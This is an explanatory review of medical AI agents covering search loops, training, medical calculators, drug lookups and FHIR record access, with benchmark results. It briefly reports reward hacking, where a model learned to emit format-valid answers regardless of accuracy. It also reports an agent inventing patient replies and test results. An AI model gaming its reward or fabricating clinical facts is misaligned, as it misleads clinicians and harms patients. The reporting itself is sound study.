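Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, describe a medical agent from Alibaba with three possible actions. It can search, which returns a list of web pages with short summaries. It can visit one of those pages, which a second model condenses to the relevant parts. Or it can answer. Before each action, the model writes down what it has established, which parts of the question remain open and what to look for next. In symbols, step t looks like this:

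(rₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁)

oₜ = F(aₜ)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ followed by (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

H is the history so far, beginning with the user's question. The model, π, uses H to produce its reasoning r and its next action a. The tool F carries out the action and returns the result o, which is added to H. Fixed RAG does this only once, with the user's question as the query.

It is difficult for an agent to know when to stop searching, because no tool can show that the search is complete. The agent can settle for the first plausible answer or continue until it reaches a limit on tool calls or text. Lin and colleagues allowed their agent 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of text. Partway through training, it finished within those limits on only 58% of the English questions in BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web.

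Long searches also fill the model's input with distracting text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPMED*, found that medical search agents often kept looking for confirmation of an answer they already had. Their agent, DeepMed, therefore uses a second model, the monitor, to track the current candidate answer. If the candidate stays the same for more than a set number of turns, the monitor ends the search and returns that answer. On MedMCQA, the monitor cut the average search from 7.8 turns to 5.2 and raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.6%. When the monitor stepped in, though, the agent had usually settled on a wrong answer, and letting the search continue rarely fixed it.

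### How errors compound

An agent that never recovers from a mistake completes n dependent steps with probability pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting each step right. If p is 90% rather than the 95% assumed earlier, the agent completes five steps 59% of the time rather than 77%, and ten steps 35% of the time. To complete five steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 98% of the time.

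Checking changes this a great deal. Suppose the agent notices a share c of its errors and repeats the failed step once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If the agent catches half of its errors, each step succeeds with probability 0.945, and the five-step chain succeeds 75% of the time. If it catches all of them, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. The formula assumes that the check never rejects a correct result. It also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is doubtful because a model that misreads a table once will probably misread it the same way again.

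Checking a different source should therefore help more than rechecking the same one. *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) describes another medical search agent. The agent's success rate on complex multi-hop questions was 34.2% higher when it looked up the same information in several places than when it only reviewed what it had already found.

Backtracking helps when the mistake came early. Lin and colleagues tried a crude version in which the software deleted everything except the question and a short task description once the history grew past a set length. The agent started again with its remaining tool calls. This throws away correct findings along with the wrong ones, but it raised the agent's BrowseComp score from 47.0% to 57.6%, and its score on a Chinese version of the test by almost as much.

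The steps also differ in difficulty, and writing a good query seems to be the easiest. In *FaithMed* (2026), two LLM judges scored five stages of evidence-based reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.9 for asking a suitable question, 0.55 for acquiring the evidence, 0.46 for appraising it, 0.4 for applying it and 0.2 for assessing the result. The judges agreed only moderately beyond chance, but both ranked the stages in the same order.

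### MedBrowseComp, an early test

In *MedBrowseComp*, Chen, Moreira and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents could follow a chain of medical facts across the web. They selected 121 clinical trials from HemOnc.org, a reference site that cancer doctors maintain. They linked each trial to its published paper, its entry in the US trial register, and its drugs' records in the Orange Book, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of approved drugs and their patents. After adding share prices for the drugs' makers, they made five questions from each trial, 605 in total, which took one to five steps to answer.

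In one of the hardest questions, the agent gets a trial's registration number and must identify the ingredient of the more effective treatment that begins with "E". It must then find the company with the most recent FDA approval for that ingredient, and that company's share price on the day of approval. Chen and colleagues describe their questions as clinically meaningful, but doctors rarely need share prices to treat patients, so the test is better evidence of how carefully an agent searches than of its medical judgment.

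Some products were too expensive or awkward to run on all 605 questions, so two of the researchers entered a subset of 50 by hand in April and May 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 19 out of 50 with ordinary search and 25.5 in its deep research mode, which allows many rounds of browsing. The half point was for a partly correct company name.

| Hops needed | o3 with ordinary search | o3 deep research |
|---|---|---|
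| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 6.5 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained even more from repeated browsing, rising from 14 to 24.5. The scores fall as the number of hops grows, but they don't follow the pⁿ formula. Under that formula, a system that is perfect at one hop would also be perfect at five. The later hops probably led to harder sources. Each row has only ten questions, so chance also matters and may explain why four hops look easier than three.

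Scores on the full set of 605 can mislead, because the correct answer to 82 of the 121 four-hop questions was some version of "not applicable". GPT-4.1 without search got 60 of the 121 right, but none of the 39 that had a real answer.

Chen and colleagues documented three typical errors. In the share-price question, an agent used up its tool calls confirming the trial and checking news reports, and had none left to look up the price. Another question was about the date attached to a drug's market exclusivity, the period when regulators keep competitors out. The agent relied on press releases instead of the Orange Book, and either gave the approval date or reported that the information was unavailable. In the third case, the agent opened the Orange Book but couldn't read its dense tables. It returned some approval dates for the cancer drug irinotecan but never found the year the drug's patent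 expired. An agent that can't read tables could do more harm with a question about doses, since drug references often put the limits for patients with weak kidneys in a table.

Starting from a good source made a large difference. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent that operated a web browser through screenshots and clicks. It returned the right PubMed number for a trial's paper 43.0% of the time when it started on the HemOnc.org homepage, compared with 11.6% when it had to find its own way to the paper. Many of its failures without that starting page were real PubMed numbers for plausible but incorrect papers, which a reader would have trouble spotting.

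### Training an agent to search

Any model that can call tools can run the search loop from written instructions, but developers get better results by training it on searches. Ordinary exam questions are poor training data for this because the model can often answer them from knowledge stored in its weights, without searching. MedResearcher-R1 and DeepMed instead learned from synthetic multi-hop questions, which software builds from a chain of facts.

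For *MedResearcher-R1*, the process went like this:

1. An LLM extracted medical terms from more than 30 million PubMed abstracts, and the developers kept the rare ones.
2. For each rare term, software searched the web and linked the facts it found into a network of diseases, drugs, genes and so on.
3. An LLM turned the longest path through the network, along with some neighbouring facts, into a question and answer.
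4. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 tried the question. If either was right more than half the time, the software wrote a new one.

DeepMed's questions also leave out the names of the main diseases, drugs and genes. One describes a group of childhood cancers, then an aggressive subtype, then an abnormal protein 438 amino acids long, and asks which genetic rearrangement produces that protein. The agent has to identify the cancer as rhabdomyosarcoma, the subtype as alveolar, and the protein as the product of the fused genes PAX3 and FOXO1. It can then find the answer, an exchange between chromosomes 2 and 13. DeepMed deliberately includes many numbers in the question because models often get numbers wrong from memory and have to look them up.

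Developers next have a strong model answer the questions with tools, and they record each search as a trajectory. They keep the trajectories that meet their standards, which usually include a correct final answer. They then train the new model to predict the reasoning and tool calls in these trajectories, but not the text that the tools returned, because the model needs to learn to write queries rather than web pages.

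The developers trained MedResearcher-R1 on 2,137 trajectories generated by o3. For about 70% of them, they gave o3 the question and an outline of the solution with the key names blanked out. For the rest, they gave it only the question. They also replaced 5% of tool results with blanks so that the model would learn to try again after a failed search.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model tries each question several times, software gives every attempt a reward R, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Both agents use a method that compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

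advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

In DeepMed, an attempt scores 0 if the answer is wrong or the format is invalid. It scores 1 if the answer is right and the search took no more turns than the average successful attempt, and somewhat less if it took more. The deduction is smaller for hard questions, which may need a longer search.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and gets two right, one after four turns and one after eight. Those two average six turns, so the longer one gets a slightly lower reward, say 0.9. Rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 give advantages of 1.10, 0.89, −1.00 and −1.00. Training then reinforces both successful searches, but the shorter one more strongly. MedResearcher-R1 similarly penalizes redundant calls, irrelevant calls and calls made after the agent already had the answer. Its reward also includes a grade from GPT-4 for medical accuracy and completeness.

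A small flaw in the reward can spoil the training. Lin and colleagues found that when they gave separate credit for correct formatting, the format improved steadily but accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving. The model had learned to produce an answer before running out of room, whether or not it was right. Accuracy improved once they stopped giving any credit for wrong answers. That reward still gives full credit for a lucky guess or a correct answer from an unreliable page.

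### What the trained agents achieved

MedResearcher-R1 scored 27.5 on the 50-question version of MedBrowseComp, two points more than o3 deep research, but a difference that small could easily be luck. Comparisons between versions of the agent are more informative, although most of those differences are small too. Without its specialized search tool, which covers FDA data, prescription databases, trial registers and PubMed, the agent scored 23.1. It scored 25.5 when trained only on recorded searches and 12.0 when trained only by reinforcement learning. The drop to 12.0 is large, probably because a model that hasn't learned to search finds too few correct answers for reinforcement learning to improve it.

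Wang and colleagues tested DeepMed on seven sets of medical questions and compared it with Qwen3-14B, the model they trained it from. DeepMed scored higher on all seven, by an average of 9.8 points. The table shows results for five of these sets. The first is the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from experts.

| Question set | Qwen3-14B | DeepMed | DeepMed's average turns |
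|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 12.8% | 26.8% | 11.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 22.4% | 36.1% | 9.4 |
| MedMCQA | 68.2% | 82.6% | 5.2 |
| MedQA | 82.2% | 88.2% | 5.0 |
| PubMedQA | 75.4% | 81.8% | 2.8 |

DeepMed usually proposed an answer early and then searched for evidence. Wang and colleagues found that searching corrected many wrong first answers and made far fewer right ones wrong.

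These gains can't all be attributed to search, because DeepMed was also trained on exam questions from the training portions of existing question sets, including MedQA, and the original model was not. During training, 13% of the pages DeepMed opened were on medical education sites such as AMBOSS and MedBullets, which publish exam-style questions with explanations. An agent with web access may therefore sometimes find a test question along with its answer.

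For comparison, Tongyi DeepResearch, a general search agent without the medical training, scored 28.2% on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, while its base model scored 14.8%. On MedQA, it scored 87.9% and the base model scored 88.1%. As with single retrieval, search helped little on familiar exam questions and much more on obscure ones.

### How far newer models have come

Models from 2026 have surpassed the 2025 results, but there is little medical evidence for this. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) reports MedBrowseComp scores of 29 for its own model, 26 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 19 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These scores can't be compared with o3's 25.5 of 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25 in *MedXIAOHE*'s comparison, but Google's deep research product built on that model answered 49% of the 50 questions in 2025. The gap probably comes from different search tools or a different selection of questions.

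Scores on BrowseComp, which inspired the design of MedBrowseComp, show the progress more clearly. Lin and colleagues list 65.8% for GPT-5.2, 59.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Steel's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% when several agents work together. It also lists a score of 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Like MedBrowseComp's, BrowseComp's questions require a long search for a short, checkable fact, though they aren't medical. The old finding that the best agents fail about half of such searches is therefore outdated for general facts, and probably for most of MedBrowseComp too.

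Lin and colleagues also built a harder medical successor, with 140 mostly Chinese questions that medical experts checked one by one. The open-weight model GLM-5 scored highest, at 58.6%. Their own much smaller agent improved from 40.7% to 55.7% after training on medical search. They didn't report scores on this test for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The test came out in April, before the most recent models.

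Open-ended research is still difficult for current models. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a November test of professional research in many fields, the top model, Claude Opus 5, covered 57% of the expected material. Search software also affected the results. Qwen3.8 Max scored 15.5 points higher for breadth with the researchers' own search framework than with its built-in search. *MedProbeBench* (2026) sets a comparable medical task, in which agents write clinical guidelines and graders check the citations claim by claim.

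### Agents against their own base models

An agent's high score doesn't show that its search loop helped, since the underlying model might have done as well alone. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing Meta's Llama-4 alone with a version of OpenManus built on it. OpenManus is an open-source agent that can browse the web, run code and edit files.

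In one test, each system questioned a simulated patient, requested test results and gave a diagnosis. Llama-4 alone was right in 51.4% of 214 cases. The unmodified OpenManus agent was right in 48.1%. Telling it to act as a physician's assistant raised this to 56.5%, and also encouraging it to use tools raised it to 60.3%. Even the best version's lead over Llama-4 wasn't statistically significant. The result was similar for 200 cases based on hospital records, where no version of the agent got more than 28% right.

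OpenManus answered 30.3% of 862 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 23.2% for Llama-4 alone, a statistically significant difference. But GPT-4.1 scored 28.8% without tools, so switching to a stronger model gave most of the same benefit.

| Test | System | Accuracy | Tokens per case or question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32 seconds |
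| Simulated patients | Best OpenManus version | 60.3% | 168,957 | 69 seconds |
| Multiple choice | Llama-4 alone | 23.2% | 276 | 0.08 seconds |
| Multiple choice | OpenManus | 30.3% | 29,150 | 20 seconds |

The agent used about 12 times as many tokens as its base model with the simulated patients, and over 100 times as many on the multiple-choice questions. At the blended price of $8 per million tokens that Steel lists for GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost of a simulated patient case would rise from about 12 cents to $1.35. A hospital might be willing to pay that for better diagnoses, but a doctor between patients may not want to wait another half minute for an uncertain gain.

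The loop also created new errors. In 205 of the 214 simulated cases, the best version of OpenManus made up a patient's reply or a test result at some point in its reasoning. A filter kept the agent from treating most of these inventions as facts, but Liu and colleagues judged that they still affected the diagnosis in 77 cases. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between those cases and the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the invented facts may have prompted the agent to gather more information.

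Llama-4 and GPT-4.1 are old models, and OpenManus added tools to a model without training it to search. DeepMed's larger gains came from training and tools together, so the two results are compatible. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested what the surrounding software adds for newer models by running GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both in their usual agent software and in a harness designed for medicine. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's largest improvement was from 0.38 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of its other scores changed by less than 0.02. Both set-ups were agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much these models gain over answering without tools.

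## Medical calculators and drug databases

Clinicians use medical calculators, which are programs that apply a published formula or add up the points in a risk score. Websites such as MDCalc offer large collections of them. An agent can call the same kind of program as a tool when a search isn't enough. For example, a search can find the formula for kidney function, but a particular patient's result has to be calculated from her age, weight and blood test.

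Without a tool, an LLM has to recall the formula and do the arithmetic while it writes the answer. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that models often got powers and logarithms slightly wrong, or recalled a different version of the formula from the one the question needed. A program applies the same formula every time and records the inputs and the result. Xu and colleagues count this record among the main benefits of tools, since a reviewer can use it to trace an error to its source.

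The model still has to choose the calculator, extract the inputs from the conversation or the patient's notes, convert the units and interpret the result.

### A kidney calculation, step by step

The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle.

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), × 0.85 for women

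The factor of 0.85 is there because women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine. The same blood creatinine level therefore indicates weaker kidneys in a woman than in a man.

For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, the first part of the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives 60 × 60 / (72 × 1.2) = 41.7. Multiplying by 0.85, the adjustment for women, gives 35.4. If the model leaves out her sex and the calculator defaults to male, the result is about 42, which is wrong for her even though the arithmetic is correct.

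| What the model does | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 35 |
| Leaves out the factor for sex | 42 |
| Enters her weight in pounds (132) as kilograms | 78 |
| Enters her creatinine in micromoles per litre (106) as mg/dL | 0.4 |
| Chooses the newer CKD-EPI equation instead | 46, adjusted for body size |

A simple check would catch the 0.4, because nobody has a creatinine level of 106 mg/dL. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a calculator tool that flags implausible values and conflicting units, and the model then extracts them again from the patient's notes. But some people weigh 132 kg, so the same check might let the 78 through.

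CKD-EPI is the usual equation for diagnosing chronic kidney disease, so its result isn't wrong in itself, but many drug labels set their limits by Cockcroft–Gault. One is the US label for Reclast, a yearly infusion for osteoporosis, which rules out the drug for patients with a clearance below 35. This woman barely qualifies. If her creatinine rose to 1.3, her clearance would be 33 and she should not have the infusion. But an agent that left out the adjustment for her sex would get 38, and one that used CKD-EPI would also get a number above the limit.

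Even entering a patient's weight can require choosing between actual and ideal weight. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 87-year-old man who weighed 48 kg, when the ideal weight for his height was 59.6 kg. The question's rule called for his actual weight, which gave a clearance of 25, while his ideal weight would have given 31.

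### How much calculators help

Ahn reports the best-known experiment on agents that use medical calculators, *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu, Rouholiman and Chu, 2025). With calculators built for each task, wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on OpenAI's GPT models. The calculators also did better than retrieval alone or a code interpreter alone.

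That ranking makes sense because a calculator both supplies the formula and does the arithmetic. Retrieval can supply only the formula, and a code interpreter does only the arithmetic. The LLaMA agents still made over three times as many errors as the GPT agents, probably because the weaker model more often chose the wrong calculator or entered the wrong inputs.

*Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, the team's own account, reports that the test covered 48 calculations, from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Websites such as MDCalc require a person to fill in a form, so the team built OpenMedCalc, a separate set of calculators that a model could call directly.

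A first version of the study appeared in December 2023, and its models are long out of date. Newer models do much better, even without ready-made calculators. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, the written rules for each calculation, its accuracy on 1,100 questions rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. The model could also run Python code, and Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that it sometimes did so even before it had the rules. Many of its errors therefore came from failing to recall the formula correctly, and supplying the rules fixed most of them.

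### Errors in the standard test

Those 1,100 questions cover 55 calculators and come from a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench, the most widely used test of medical calculation. Each question pairs a patient's notes with a request for a specific result, such as a stroke risk score. A formula result counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer, while a risk score must match exactly.

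The benchmark's original reference answers were unreliable. To produce them, GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, and scripts computed the results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro to recalculate all 1,047 test answers from the patients' notes. The copies could use web search and Python but didn't see the original answers. The researchers generally kept a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

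In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and extracted a value that no living person could have. In another, the question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. The right response was to abstain, but the original test gave no credit for that.

Three physicians then worked out their own answers to the 50 questions on which the original and new answers disagreed most. Their answers matched the new one 37 times and the original 10 times. Because these were the most disputed cases, the original answers were right much more often overall than 10 times in 50.

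Ye and colleagues also regraded four leading models from early 2026. The models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Some of that gain may come from mistakes that the models share with Gemini, which produced most of the corrections. But the original test clearly understates how well models calculate.

The bad answers also affected training. One copy of a small model, trained on the original answers, scored 38.4% on the physicians' 50 questions, while another copy, trained on the new answers, scored 51.9%.

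Krohn-Grimberghe checked the calculators themselves and found more than 20 errors. In one score, a misspelled variable name, "liver_diease", meant that patients with liver disease got zero points for it. Another calculator, which converts opioid doses to the equivalent dose of morphine, multiplied the strength of fentanyl patches by 0.13 instead of 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour is equivalent to 60 mg of morphine a day, but the calculator would return about 3 mg. A doctor who relied on it could badly underestimate how much opioid the patient was already taking.

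People had reviewed and published these calculators, and other researchers had used them for well over a year. How far a calculator can be trusted therefore depends on how well it was tested, and an agent that calls a faulty one will repeat its error for every patient.

### Calculating from patient notes

In October 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a study that separates the model's errors from the calculator's. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each of the 55 MedCalc-Bench calculators and wrote a program to apply them. It tested each program on eight worked examples and could revise it up to four times. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained for the next step, then read each patient's notes and filled in the inputs. It was given a list of what each calculator needs, with the allowed units.

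| Set-up, on 1,100 questions from the corrected test | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer without tools | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up the rules or testing them | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with programs that GPT-5.5 wrote from the rules and tested | 86.7% |

So using a program without testing it was little better than using none. Looking up the rules and testing the code added over 13 points combined, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

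The small model extracted 97.5% of individual inputs correctly. For a score with ten inputs, it would get all ten right only 78% of the time if the errors were independent, and one wrong input can change the result.

Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 came from extraction and 66 from the programs. In one extraction error, the model didn't infer that a man with chest pain had high cholesterol, even though he was taking the cholesterol-lowering drug atorvastatin, so his heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. In one program error, the model had correctly extracted a dose of hydrocortisone to convert into dexamethasone, another steroid. The program looked for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone" and used the wrong conversion. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about a fifth too low. The bug hadn't shown up in any of the eight test examples.

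Specialized calculators may matter less as models improve. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from February 2026, when it wrote and ran its own Python code, almost the same as their own system's score. A hospital may still prefer fixed programs because it can test them once and know that every patient gets the same formula. Both results cover only the 55 familiar calculators, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are now available.

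### When nobody names the calculator

Questions in MedCalc-Bench name the result to calculate. A doctor is more likely to ask whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat should take a blood thinner, which calls for one score for stroke risk and another for bleeding risk. A member of the public may not know that either score exists.

*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 medical calculators. The best agent got 80% of results right when the question named one calculator, and 60% when it described a clinical goal that required several. The agent was also less accurate with calculators that took more inputs, getting 69% right with up to three inputs and 43% with more than seven.

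When the question named the calculator, nearly all the errors were in the inputs, and unit conversion accounted for only about 8%. With the vaguer questions, about four in five errors were in choosing the calculators. These proportions are rough because the paper describes a manual review of 50 failed cases, but its table lists more than 2,000 errors.

Some calculators need the output of another calculator. Zhao and colleagues had their software check each input for missing values, wrong types and wrong units, then compare it with the patient's notes before running the calculation. Without these checks, the share of correct final results in these chained calculations fell from 76% to 65%.

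In *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents had a harder task. They received 118 vague requests and had to find the patient's data in a hospital-style database, with web search and Python available. On average, the best performer, Claude Opus 4.5, chose 67% of the required calculators and found 71% of the required data, but only 34% of its calculations gave the right result. Mistakes at each stage add up, much as they do in a multi-step search.

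Most models also rarely used the tools that could have helped. GPT-5 ran Python about once every 17 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 ran it about four times per task. Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model to use every tool heavily, and it ran Python about eight times per task. It found slightly more of the data than Claude Opus 4.5 but got only 20% of its calculations right. Calling a tool more often doesn't help much if the model gives it the wrong rules or inputs.

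Developers have since replaced all the leading models in that test, so current agents would probably score higher. The results still show that a high score on MedCalc-Bench is weak evidence that an agent will notice when a calculation is needed.

### Calculators that a model builds

People have turned only a fraction of published risk scores into online calculators. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMD*, tried to automate the work with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

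1. A keyword search of PubMed returned 339,952 articles.
2. GPT-3.5 read the abstracts and kept 33,033 that seemed to describe a new risk score.
3. GPT-4 turned these into 24,190 draft calculators, each with Python code, the patients it applies to and the meaning of each score.
4. GPT-4 checked each draft against six criteria, such as whether the code matched the abstract. Only 2,164 passed all six.

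The resulting collection, RiskCalcs, includes many calculators that are hard to find elsewhere. Three reviewers examined 100 calculators from the collection, the 50 most cited and a random sample of 50 others. They found no online version for 96% of the random sample.

The reviewers rated the calculation logic correct 87.6% of the time and the interpretation 89.0% of the time. The calculators also passed 91.6% of 500 unit tests, in which a reviewer worked out the answer to a made-up case by hand and compared it with the program's. The pass rate fell to 84.0% on 100 harder cases that the researchers wrote, many of them near the cut-off between two risk groups, where a small error is most likely to change a patient's treatment.

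An agent that used RiskCalcs then answered 350 multiple-choice questions, called RiskQA. With GPT-4, it got 87.7% right, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. Jin and colleagues built RiskQA only from calculators and test cases that reviewers had found to be correct. The result therefore shows that the agent can find and use a good calculator among more than 2,000, but not how it performs when the calculator a question calls for is faulty. The GPT-4 agent chose the intended calculator for 82.3% of the questions, so some right answers must have come from a different calculator or from the answer options.

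The agent did worse on real patients. The researchers ran 16 common emergency calculators, selected by physicians, on 698 emergency department notes. For each calculator, physicians reviewed the five patients the agent ranked highest risk. They judged about 11% of these patients ineligible for the calculator. Among the rest, they rated 52.3% of the calculations fully correct and 28.5% partly correct. The agent did worst on a heart risk score and a rule for deciding who needs a neck scan, because it made incorrect assumptions about information missing from the notes.

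The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model would write better code, but some of the risk comes from the method. An abstract may omit how the original study defined "recent surgery" or which patients it excluded, and a better model can't recover missing details. A unit test checks that the program follows the published score, but not that the score predicts well in another country or that doctors still use it. When no other version exists online, a clinician who doubts a result can't quickly compare it with another.

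An automatically built calculator could still be useful as a draft. Before an agent uses it with patients, someone needs to check it against the full paper and test it with values on both sides of every cut-off.

### Looking up drugs

Drug questions often need an exact rule, such as the maximum dose for someone with poor kidney function, rather than a calculation. A drug database stores these rules as separate entries for each drug, so a tool can return the right one without ranking thousands of passages.

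A drug lookup usually begins by converting the drug's name into a code. In the United States, developers can use RxNorm, a free list from the National Library of Medicine that links brand names to ingredients. To check whether a combination tablet such as Zestoretic interacts with ibuprofen, the tool can then check each ingredient separately. Depending on the database, the result may be a severity rating with a short explanation, a dose limit or a section of the official label.

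In 2025, Harvard researchers released TxAgent, an agent built around such lookups. It can choose from 211 tools, many of which search a particular part of the FDA's drug labels. For a patient with kidney disease, it might look up a drug label's advice on kidney function, check the result against her other medicines and then search for an alternative. It runs on a small version of Llama that the researchers trained on examples of tool use.

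A drug lookup can fail at the first step by matching the wrong name. The hydrocortisone error in Zhong and colleagues' study is typical, because one drug's name contained another's. The same brand name can also refer to different drugs in different countries. The FDA warned in 2006 that Flomax was a prostate drug in the United States but an anti-inflammatory in Italy. An Italian visitor who asked an American agent about taking Flomax with blood-pressure tablets could get accurate advice about the prostate drug instead of the anti-inflammatory they take. Asking for the active ingredient on the packet would prevent this.

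A less visible problem is that a database may lack a new drug, a herbal remedy or an over-the-counter product. If the tool returns an empty list, the model may report that there is no interaction when the database has no entry for the product. A well-designed tool returns different messages for "no interaction found" and "drug not recognized". Developers also have fewer free sources because the National Library of Medicine closed its public interaction-checking service in January 2024. They now have to license a commercial database or extract interactions from label text.

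Drug interaction databases can also return too many warnings. Clinicians override most of the ones they see in hospital prescribing software, often because the risk is minor or the patient already takes both drugs safely. An agent that repeats every warning would make the important ones easy to miss, and could frighten someone into stopping a medicine they need. If it filters them, the model has to judge which ones matter and may leave out an important one.

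A drug interaction checker given only two drug names returns the same warning for everyone who takes them. An agent can judge more safely whether that warning is urgent if it also has the patient's age, full medication list and a correct calculation of kidney function.

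## Patient records and faulty tool responses

An electronic health record usually contains the age, medication list and kidney results that make a drug warning specific to one person. An agent that reads the record can tailor its answer to that person, but an answer based on another patient's blood test would look just as personal.

Clinicians also use LLMs with access to patient records to save reading time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a month-long pilot at a Brussels hospital, where 28 physicians used an LLM connected to the record system. They most often asked it to summarize, find information and draft notes.

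### Reading a record through FHIR

The standard interface is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which gives health data the same basic structure in different hospitals' systems. It divides a record into small entries called resources. A blood test result is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest and a diagnosis is a Condition. To check the kidneys and medicines of the 74-year-old woman in the ibuprofen example, an agent might send three requests:

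1. `GET /Patient?identifier=H48213` looks her up by her hospital number and returns her FHIR identifier, say `p907`.
2. `GET /Observation?patient=p907&code=2160-0&_sort=-date` returns her blood creatinine results, newest first. The code comes from LOINC, an international list of codes for medical tests.
3. `GET /MedicationRequest?patient=p907&status=active` returns her current prescriptions.

Before using a creatinine result, the agent has to confirm that it belongs to the patient and comes from the right test, since urine creatinine has a different code and normal range from blood creatinine. It also has to check the sample's date and the result's status, because a laboratory may release a preliminary value and correct it later.

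Agents can make mistakes in their first requests for patient records. *GRASP* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 on record tasks, describes agents that request test results before the patient lookup has returned, or that put the hospital number where the server expects the FHIR identifier. If the server responds with an empty list, the agent may conclude, for example, that the patient has never had a kidney test.

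### Two tests of record access

MedAgentBench measures whether an agent can complete tasks in a simulated hospital record system. According to *Medmarks* (2026), two internal-medicine physicians wrote the 300 tasks, and the records come from 100 de-identified Stanford patients. Some tasks only require finding a result, while others require an action, such as ordering the right dose of potassium for a patient whose level is low. In 2025 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks.

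*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests only question answering. It pairs 2,931 questions from clinicians with real, de-identified hospital records. It also lists the resources an agent needs for each question, so the search and the answer can be scored separately. For about 24% of the questions, the correct response is that the record contains no matching entry.

The average patient record in FHIR-AgentBench has about 9,000 resources, or about 3 million tokens, so an agent has to search the record rather than read all of it. The results for OpenAI's o4-mini show that searching well isn't enough to answer questions correctly.

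| Set-up with o4-mini | Needed resources found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 58% | 22% |
| Repeated searches | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches, plus Python code to analyse the results | 68% | 50% |

Repeated searching found more of the needed data but didn't improve the answers until the agent could also process the data with code. Agents often failed to follow the links between FHIR resources. In one case, an agent retrieved all 77 of a patient's medication orders and still reported no prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach medicine, during the last hospital stay. The orders linked to separate resources that held the drug names, and the agent never opened them. If an agent overlooked lisinopril in the same way, it would miss one of the main reasons to warn the woman about ibuprofen.

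Other errors came from looking in the wrong place. An agent searched for a patient's breathing rate with the standard LOINC code, but the hospital had used its own code, so the search returned nothing. Another agent had to count how often staff had recorded output from a patient's stoma. It searched procedures instead of observations and answered 0 instead of 68.

These agents used models from 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports that its best system answered 77% of questions correctly, a rate it still describes as "well below the bar for autonomous clinical use".

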